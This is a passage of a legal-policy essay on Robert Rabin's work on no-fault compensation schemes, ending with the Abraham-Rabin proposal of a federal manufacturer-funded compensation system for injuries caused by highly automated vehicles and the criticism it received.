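Rabin and his co-authors thought most highly of workers' compensation. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), Abraham and Rabin call it the most far-reaching tort reform ever adopted and observe that nobody has any significant desire to go back. However, total premiums rose from $25 billion in 1984 to more than $60 billion in 1991, and disputes also increased. The scheme also works much better for a crushed hand than for a lung disease that might have come from work or from something else. In asbestos cases, the right to sue companies other than the employer undid much of the bargain. Injured workers collected their benefits and then sued the asbestos manufacturers, so in Rabin's view the scheme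 was in effect financing the lawsuits.

Auto no-fault can leave room for lawsuits more safely, because most car accidents cause minor injuries that modest benefits cover in full. Its record is still disappointing. Only twelve states had such a system by 2019, and Nora Freeman Engstrom, in the 2012 symposium on Rabin's work, traced its decline partly to costs that supporters had not expected. One weakness is that a claimant just below a cost threshold for suing has a reason to run up more medical bills. There is also little evidence that premiums make anyone drive more carefully. Abraham and Rabin quote Engstrom's finding that it remains "surprisingly unclear" how reliably insurers base a driver's premium on the accident costs that driver causes.

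The vaccine program, which Congress created in 1986 after manufacturers threatened to leave the market, ought to be an easier case. A child usually reacts soon after a dose of an identifiable product, and an official list of reactions replaces expert testimony about the cause. Rabin thought it the least problematic of the schemes he examined, but even in 1993 he noted lengthy appeals, a backlog of cases and scientific panels that questioned many of the listed reactions. Claimants whose injuries are not on the list have to prove causation individually, so the cause can still be disputed even though fault is not at issue. In 2015 Engstrom found that the program had become slow and adversarial, although it was supposed to be neither.

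### Why toxic harm is difficult

Rabin's 1993 article centered on that problem. He recognized that courts handled asbestos and other toxic substance cases poorly, with most of the money going to lawyers and other expenses. In airline crash cases, by contrast, victims' families received nearly three-quarters of the money. Both kinds of case can involve many people, so the number of claims alone did not explain the trouble with asbestos. It was also hard to prove what had caused each illness.

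Strict liability would not solve this. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes nuclear plant operators liable for a serious accident regardless of fault and pools the cost among them. In 1993 the pool came to about $7 billion. But each claimant would still have to prove that radiation had caused her illness. Rabin compared this with a lawsuit over atomic bomb tests in Nevada, in which the trial court took five years to dispose of the case, though it tried only 24 of the 1,192 claims.

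A toxic compensation scheme would therefore need a list, like the vaccine program's, of dangerous substances and the diseases they cause. Anyone with a listed disease and sufficient exposure would qualify unless there was strong contrary evidence. Rabin illustrated the difficulty with a drug that raises the rate of liver cancer from four to nine in every thousand users. It causes five of the nine cancers, but nobody can tell which five.

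The fund could pay each victim five-ninths of the normal benefit, much as the 1991 study proposed for court cases. Rabin rejected this for a no-fault scheme because victims would already have given up compensation for pain and suffering and perhaps for a third of their lost wages. A further cut would deny them the basic protection they were supposed to get in return. He preferred to pay all nine victims in full and, if that proved too expensive, to make the test for listing a substance stricter. This is humane, but in his example the companies would pay for almost twice as many cancers as they caused.

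Officials would also need a way to learn which substances to list. Lawsuits had exposed the dangers of asbestos and of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, because plaintiffs could force companies to hand over internal documents. A scheme that ended lawsuits might leave such dangers hidden. Rabin suggested a special panel of judges who would transfer cases to the scheme once a new mass injury became apparent. But he saw that if the judges acted too early, the documents might never come out, and if they waited too long, the parties would already have spent the money that the scheme was supposed to save.

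He concluded that victims should have to make a final choice between the scheme and the courts, with a low cap on pain and suffering damages for those who sued. The cap would discourage most people from suing, but the option to sue would give them a way out if the scheme's benefits became inadequate or its officials unreasonable.

Rabin was less sure how to divide the cost. He supported a tax that varies with risk, mainly because he thought it fairer that those who create more risk should pay more. The tax would probably do little to encourage safety, because a manager is unlikely to be much influenced by an illness that may appear in thirty years, when the company may no longer exist. Even with such a tax, drug companies and chemical companies would each object to paying for the other's victims.

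He called the case for such a scheme "uneasy" and advised waiting. He thought the argument for a fund would be very strong if another disaster on the scale of asbestos was likely, with tens of thousands of related claims across the country. He thought courts could probably manage by grouping claims if the future brought only local pollution cases and the occasional harmful drug. Even a strong argument might not be enough to create a fund, however. Asbestos claims kept arriving for years, but a bill to replace the lawsuits with a $140 billion fund stalled in the Senate in 2006.

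### The September 11th fund

Congress acted far more quickly in 2001, passing a law within eleven days of the September 11 attacks. The law limited the airlines' liability and, as Sebok (2004) explains in *The Special Master's Report on the September 11th Victims Compensation Fund*, created a no-fault government fund whose claimants waived their right to sue. The fund paid about $7 billion, and about 97 percent of the families of those killed took part. Rabin gave a preliminary assessment in *The Quest for Fairness in Compensating Victims of September 11* (2001). In *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund* (2003), he doubted that the fund was a model for the future.

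The fund was an unusual no-fault scheme by the standards of his 1993 article. Qualifying injuries were easy to identify, but the fund did not replace full damages with quick, standard benefits, as no-fault schemes usually do. Officials estimated what each victim would have earned, so awards for deaths ranged from $250,000 to about $7 million. Such differences can be justified in a lawsuit because the defendant is paying for the loss it caused. It is much harder to justify having taxpayers give a banker's family several times as much as a dishwasher's. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, came to believe that the families' awards should have been equal.

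It is also hard to say why these victims deserved so much more than people who lose relatives to a hurricane or an ordinary murder. In a 2007 article, Rabin and Stephen Sugarman examined the case for special treatment of terrorism victims. The high rate of participation does not prove that such treatment was justified, because the families' alternative was a difficult lawsuit against airlines whose liability Congress had just limited.

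The ABA Journal reported that many legal experts likewise considered the fund a workable response to a unique disaster but questioned its value as a model. It also reported the regret of some relatives, who had wanted a lawsuit for the information it might uncover and not for the money. Their regret shows that a fund can pay people efficiently and still not give them what they wanted from a court, which is close to the point John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky later made against Rabin's approach.

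### Tobacco, opioids and the conditions for success

Governments won billions of dollars from tobacco and opioid companies, but nobody set up a fund for smokers or people addicted to prescription painkillers. Rabin gave a conference paper on no-fault compensation for tobacco-related disease in 1997, and he returned to the subject with Engstrom in *The Road Not Taken* (2020). They argued for an alternative to lawsuits in a companion article, quoted in a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Tort law, they wrote, "does not, and logically cannot, serve its compensatory function" for these victims, and lawsuits by governments leave them "on the outside looking in".

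The obstacles are largely those that Rabin described in 1993. He pointed out that victims of toxic substances had generally not known of the danger, with smoking the major exception. Paying smokers regardless of fault is harder to defend politically because every pack carried a warning. He also doubted that a scheme for drug injuries would work, because patients sometimes ignore instructions, doctors stand between the manufacturer and the user, and people take several drugs at once. All three complications are common with opioids.

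Cost would be another obstacle. Smoking kills roughly 480,000 Americans a year. Paying only $100,000 for each death would cost $48 billion a year, while the 1998 tobacco settlement was worth about $8 billion a year to the states. The tobacco companies also had little reason to support such a fund, since they had been winning most lawsuits brought by individual smokers.

Rabin's work suggests that a scheme is most likely to succeed when the connection between an activity and an injury is plain. Vaccines were his main example, and he thought a nuclear accident might also qualify. The benefits have to be high enough to make giving up a lawsuit reasonable, and the scheme has to replace most lawsuits or it will just be a second system alongside them. He also argued, in *Some Reflections on the Process of Tort Reform* (1988), that broad no-fault laws had passed only during wider movements for social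 reform. Congress passed narrower ones to protect nuclear operators, vaccine manufacturers and airlines from liabilities that it feared might drive them out of business.

Car crashes meet the first condition better than toxic exposures do, because it is usually clear when a crash happened and which vehicles were in it.

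## Automated vehicles, 2017 to 2026

Before he wrote about automated cars, Rabin wrote about their regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency in charge of car safety. His chapter on the agency appeared in 2017 in a book of essays on the work of Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, and Abraham and Rabin drew on its findings in 2019. NHTSA had mostly set important new standards only when Congress made it do so, or after long delays. It preferred recalls, which provoke less opposition from industry, but it handled those badly too. Government auditors who studied the 2014 recall of General Motors ignition switches found that the agency did not properly check the data it received and that its staff had too little training in statistics.

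An agency that had struggled to deal with defective ignition switches seemed unlikely to keep up with driving software, so Rabin and Abraham concluded that the threat of liability would still have to provide some of the incentive for safety.

In March 2018 an Uber car in autonomous mode killed a woman who was walking her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. That same week, Rabin went through the possible claims in Stanford Law School's *Uber Self-Driving Cars, Liability, and Regulation*. If the safety driver had been careless, Uber would be liable. If the automated system had failed to notice the woman, Uber and the manufacturer could face products liability. The woman might also have been partly at fault. A claim against Arizona, which had opened its roads without strict testing rules, might be barred by immunity.

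Automated vehicles attracted Rabin because they raised familiar legal problems in a new setting. "I'm not particularly interested in cars; it's the policy that I find interesting," he said in *Stanford Law Professor Robert Rabin*, a Stanford Law School magazine article about the proposal he was about to publish with Abraham.

### Suing over software that learns

The proposal uses a scale of automation from SAE International, an engineering body. A Level 2 car can steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3, the car monitors the road itself but may signal the driver to take over. A Level 4 car needs no human help within certain areas or conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. Abraham and Rabin call Levels 4 and 5 highly automated vehicles (HAVs) and everything below them conventional vehicles (CVs).

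Suppose a highly automated vehicle fails to detect a cyclist in low sun and hits him. There is no driver to sue for negligence, so he must usually show that the car had a design defect and identify a reasonable alternative design. If a chainsaw had injured him, he could point to a better guard on a competitor's saw, but a comparable alternative is much harder to find for driving software. Other companies' programs may be trade secrets, or nearly the same as the one that failed. The program also keeps changing as the manufacturer retrains it on new driving data. The company might update the software after the crash, but federal evidence rules generally forbid using a later fix to prove a defect. The case would depend on expensive expert testimony from both sides.

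In a 2023 Stanford Law School interview, *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets*, Rabin rejected the suggestion that the cars' recordings would make liability easier to assign. A recording can show that the car never braked, but not whether a better program was feasible.

Courts might avoid some of this difficulty by comparing the car with a careful human driver, since nobody needs to read the code to see that a car should not run a red light. Rabin came close to this view in a comment for Reuters' *Driverless car problems are outpacing liability laws* (2023). He thought an injured woman who had done nothing improper "wouldn't have to show much more" than that the vehicle had behaved unreasonably and that its algorithm had a design defect. Proving the defect is expensive, though, and a court that insisted on it would need expert testimony again. The comparison also fails in crashes that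 no person could have avoided but better software might have. Such crashes should make up a growing share as the cars improve, so the argument for a new system is stronger for the future than for the present.

The savings from a new system are uncertain. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1991 Rand estimate that true no-fault insurance would cut the overhead of compensating car injuries from 33 percent to 26 percent. That reduction is modest, but the estimate covers ordinary crashes, in which nobody has to analyze software.

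### Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility

Their alternative, Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility (MER), would apply the idea of enterprise liability through a federal fund. Congress would create it and override state law. MER would start when HAVs made up 25 percent of registered vehicles, a figure they called a placeholder. They thought it would be unfair and politically difficult before then to apply separate rules to a few cars whose problems nobody could fully foresee. They left out Level 3 cars because someone would have to decide after each crash whether the car or the driver had been in control.

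Once the system began, passengers, pedestrians and cyclists could collect for any bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of an HAV. They would not have to prove a defect, but they would still need a real causal connection, so a cyclist who rode into the back of an HAV as it was properly stopping would get nothing. The fund would not pay for injuries that an owner caused by neglecting maintenance or software updates, but it would have to prove the neglect. Ordinary insurance would still cover property damage.

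MER would be the exclusive remedy against manufacturers and their parts suppliers, even if the brakes and not the software had failed. Otherwise the parties would fight over which of the two had caused the crash. There are three exceptions:

- Victims could still sue for punitive damages, where state law allows them, if a manufacturer or supplier had behaved egregiously.
- They could sue outsiders who contributed to the crash, such as a hacker, a vandal or a negligent highway authority.
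- MER would not apply if the owner had modified the car in a way that caused the accident.

In 1993, Rabin had raised the worry that ending lawsuits would leave dangers hidden in company files. The punitive damages exception partly addresses this, because a lawyer with grounds for a punitive damages claim could still demand the files. But the exception also gives lawyers for badly injured people a reason to look for egregious conduct, which could revive the arguments over software that MER is supposed to end.

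Manufacturers would at first pay into the fund according to market share. Later, each would pay according to how often and how badly its cars hurt people, which would reward safer designs. Abraham and Rabin thought this would also deal with the "trolley problem", the choice a car might face between hitting a pole and swerving into pedestrians, because the manufacturer would pay for the consequences either way. However, benefits depend partly on wages, so the cheapest choice for the manufacturer may not be the right one. Abraham and Rabin would let regulators dictate the programming if manufacturers made unacceptable choices.

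A victim would file a claim with the HAV owner's car insurer, which would pass it to the fund for a commission. If the fund refused to pay in full, an administrative law judge would reconsider the facts, usually on the documents alone. A federal district court could overturn the judge's decision only if it was arbitrary or contrary to law.

### What an injured passenger would receive

The suggested benefits are unlimited medical expenses, up to $1 million in lost wages and up to $500,000 for permanent or long-term injuries, according to a schedule. If a victim died, the heirs would receive up to $1 million. Patients would pay a small part of their medical costs, for example 10 percent of a hospital bill, up to $1,000.

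Suppose a crash leaves an engineer with a $200,000 hospital bill, $1.4 million in lost wages and an injury that the schedule values at $300,000.

| Loss | Amount | MER pays |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital bill | $200,000 | $199,000 |
| Lost wages | $1,400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Scheduled injury | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $1,900,000 | $1,499,000 |

She is $401,000 short. If she sued and won, she might recover the full $1.9 million, but after a lawyer took a third she would have about $1.27 million, less any experts' fees. On these assumptions she would do better in court only if the jury valued her pain and suffering at more than about $650,000. She might also lose the case. However, the fund would pay her wages in installments, and people with higher earnings would lose more to the cap.

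Abraham and Rabin defended the cap as a compromise. All buyers would pay for the coverage through the price of the car, so a higher limit would make people with low incomes pay more to insure people with high incomes. Buyers could purchase extra coverage, perhaps up to $10 million.

### People in conventional cars

The plan is least complete for crashes between an HAV and a conventional car. If a quarter of vehicles are HAVs and crashes pair them at random, about 38 percent of two-car crashes will involve one of each and about 6 percent will involve two HAVs. Mixed crashes would therefore matter much more than those between two HAVs when the system started.

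Abraham and Rabin give three options for people hurt in the conventional car. They could keep their right to sue, which would preserve the litigation over software. They could claim from MER, which would give manufacturers a reason to build cars that avoid bad human drivers but would make them pay for some drunk and distracted ones. The third option would require owners of conventional cars to buy their own no-fault insurance, which would spare manufacturers the cost but weaken that incentive. Abraham and Rabin answer several objections to the second option but do not choose among the three.

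They are clearer about passengers in the HAV, who would collect from MER. They would prefer to bar these passengers from suing the other driver, but if that proved politically impossible, they would let passengers sue the driver for whatever MER did not cover.

### Critics and replies

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought the plan might not suit the way people would use automated vehicles. In *Commuting to Mars* (2019), he called it sensible for the way people use cars now, but expected companies or cities to own fleets of automated vehicles. He argued that a company that builds and operates its own cars has different incentives from one that sells them. He recalled that in the 1990s the Department of Transportation had expected the intelligence to be in the road, with cars following virtual rails. If Congress had written a liability law around that prediction,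 it would be of little use today. He preferred to let states experiment, as they had with workers' compensation.

In *The Future is Almost Here*, Abraham and Rabin (2019) argued that the question of ownership made no difference to their proposal. If Google or Uber turned out to be mainly responsible for the vehicles, it could pay into the fund instead of Ford or Toyota. To the objection that it was too soon to act, they replied that the 25 percent threshold would leave time to see how people actually traveled. They added that products liability law would apply by default if nothing were done, so doing nothing would also be a choice.

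They were right that a fund can collect from a fleet company as easily as from a carmaker, but they were too quick to say that ownership makes no difference. Their own proposal would let a passenger sue a ride-hailing company that had negligently maintained its car. Such cases might be rare with private owners, but if one company designs, updates, maintains and runs the cars, a seriously injured passenger has a strong reason to blame the crash on maintenance and seek full damages in court. The line between bad maintenance and bad design would then matter a great deal. Fleets also complicate the threshold, because a robotaxi travels several times as far in a year as a private car. HAVs could therefore be doing much more than a quarter of the driving before they reached a quarter of registrations.

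Calo also asked why cars should have such a scheme when surgical robots and drones raise similar problems. Rabin and Abraham agreed that their theory might extend well beyond cars but declined to design schemes for other machines. They pointed out that American compensation schemes have always dealt with one problem at a time, and that a single system for all accidents, like New Zealand's, was politically impossible in the United States. Rabin's studies of vaccines and toxic substances support their caution. The cause of harm would be harder to identify after robotic surgery than after a collision, because the patient may simply have been very ill.

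Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University and a co-author of recent editions of Rabin's casebook, proposed in a 2017 article to keep products liability but change the test for design defects. A manufacturer would not be liable for a design defect if testing before sale showed its car to be at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles and the manufacturer had warned buyers of the remaining risk. He meant this standard for the transition to automated vehicles.

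Abraham and Rabin thought Geistfeld's standard was too low. They cited forecasts that automation would prevent 80 to 90 percent of accidents, which would make the cars five to ten times as safe. A manufacturer could meet the standard with half that performance and then face no design claims from the people its cars still injured. They added that a chainsaw's guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one without a guard.

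Early results suggest that the choice of measure would matter too. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) cites industry figures from about 7 million miles of Level 4 driving, in which the cars had 85 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers but only 57 percent fewer crashes reported to police. That makes the cars more than six times as safe by the first measure but little more than twice as safe by the second. Courts could, however, use Geistfeld's test now, whereas MER could not take effect until the 25 percent threshold is reached.

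Ellen Bublick reviewed a draft of the MER article for Jotwell in 2018. She admired its practicality but noted that the new regime closely resembled the enterprise liability Rabin had described in 1996. She found the idea "sound and adaptive, but far from disruptive". The resemblance is hardly a defect, since the proposal is openly modeled on workers' compensation. But it means that the argument for MER does not rest on automation alone, and that the old doubts about enterprise liability still apply.

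She also argued that snow, road design and communication network failures will continue to contribute to crashes, and that someone will have to decide when to attribute an accident to the vehicle. The final article allows claims against highway authorities, though government immunity may defeat them. It has no separate rule for weather. Its broad test would probably make the manufacturer pay when an HAV skids on ice. Its reasoning about incentives supports that result, since a company that pays for unavoidable accidents has a reason to look for ways to prevent them. Whether it is fair to charge a manufacturer for an ice storm is a harder question, which the article barely addresses.

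### Robotaxis, Tesla and Congress

When California allowed Waymo and Cruise to run paid robotaxis around the clock in San Francisco in 2023, Rabin described manufacturer enterprise responsibility (MER) as still theoretical. He predicted that a few serious incidents would lead to a hasty retreat by regulators or the companies themselves. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the robotaxi business, but Waymo kept growing.

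Most litigation has instead involved Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that MER would not cover. "Partial automation puts lots of responsibility on the driver," Rabin told the Daily Journal's *EV litigation, regulation will continue changing* (2024). The newspaper reported two California verdicts for Tesla from 2023, one of them in the case of a driver who died after his car left a freeway and hit a tree. Rabin again recommended a no-fault system for fully automated cars and insisted that it be national. (The newspaper placed his article in the *Stanford Law Review* of 2018, but it appeared in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2019.)

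In August 2025, by contrast, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should have kept drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Jurors could understand that alternative design without studying how the software learns. The verdict therefore suggests that courts can handle some automation cases, but it is weak evidence about cars with no driver.

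Those cars are still very rare. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026), Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and hoped to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. The United States has more than 280 million registered vehicles, so Waymo's fleet is roughly one in 70,000 of them. Even if other companies had ten times as many Level 4 cars, the total would be less than 0.02 percent of registered vehicles, while MER would start at about 70 million cars.

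Calo's prediction about ownership has held so far. The Congressional Research Service found in July 2026 that Level 4 cars operated only in limited deployments, such as taxi and ride-hailing services in certain cities, and that nobody was selling a Level 5 car.

Its account of NHTSA also largely supports Rabin's pessimism. The agency has considered a dozen rules on automated driving since 2018 and has completed one, which adapted crash protection standards in 2022. It has done better at gathering information, and since 2021 it has required manufacturers to report crashes involving automated systems. Manufacturers can now carry out some recalls by sending new software to the cars. The federal government was also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

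Congress has focused more on getting automated vehicles onto the road than on compensating the people they injure. The bills that the Congressional Research Service lists deal with matters such as safety standards, crash data and limits on state regulation. In May 2026 a House committee approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which would direct the government to adopt SAE's definitions of automation or write its own. MER would need such definitions, because a car's level of automation would determine whether people it injured could sue.

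Some companies want protection from lawsuits without a fund to compensate injured people. Short (2026) reported in *Uber and Lyft Want Congress to Let Them Off the Hook* that the two ride-hailing companies were lobbying in June 2026 for broad immunity in the next federal transportation bill. Rabin and Abraham would also take away most injured people's right to sue, but only in exchange for guaranteed benefits.
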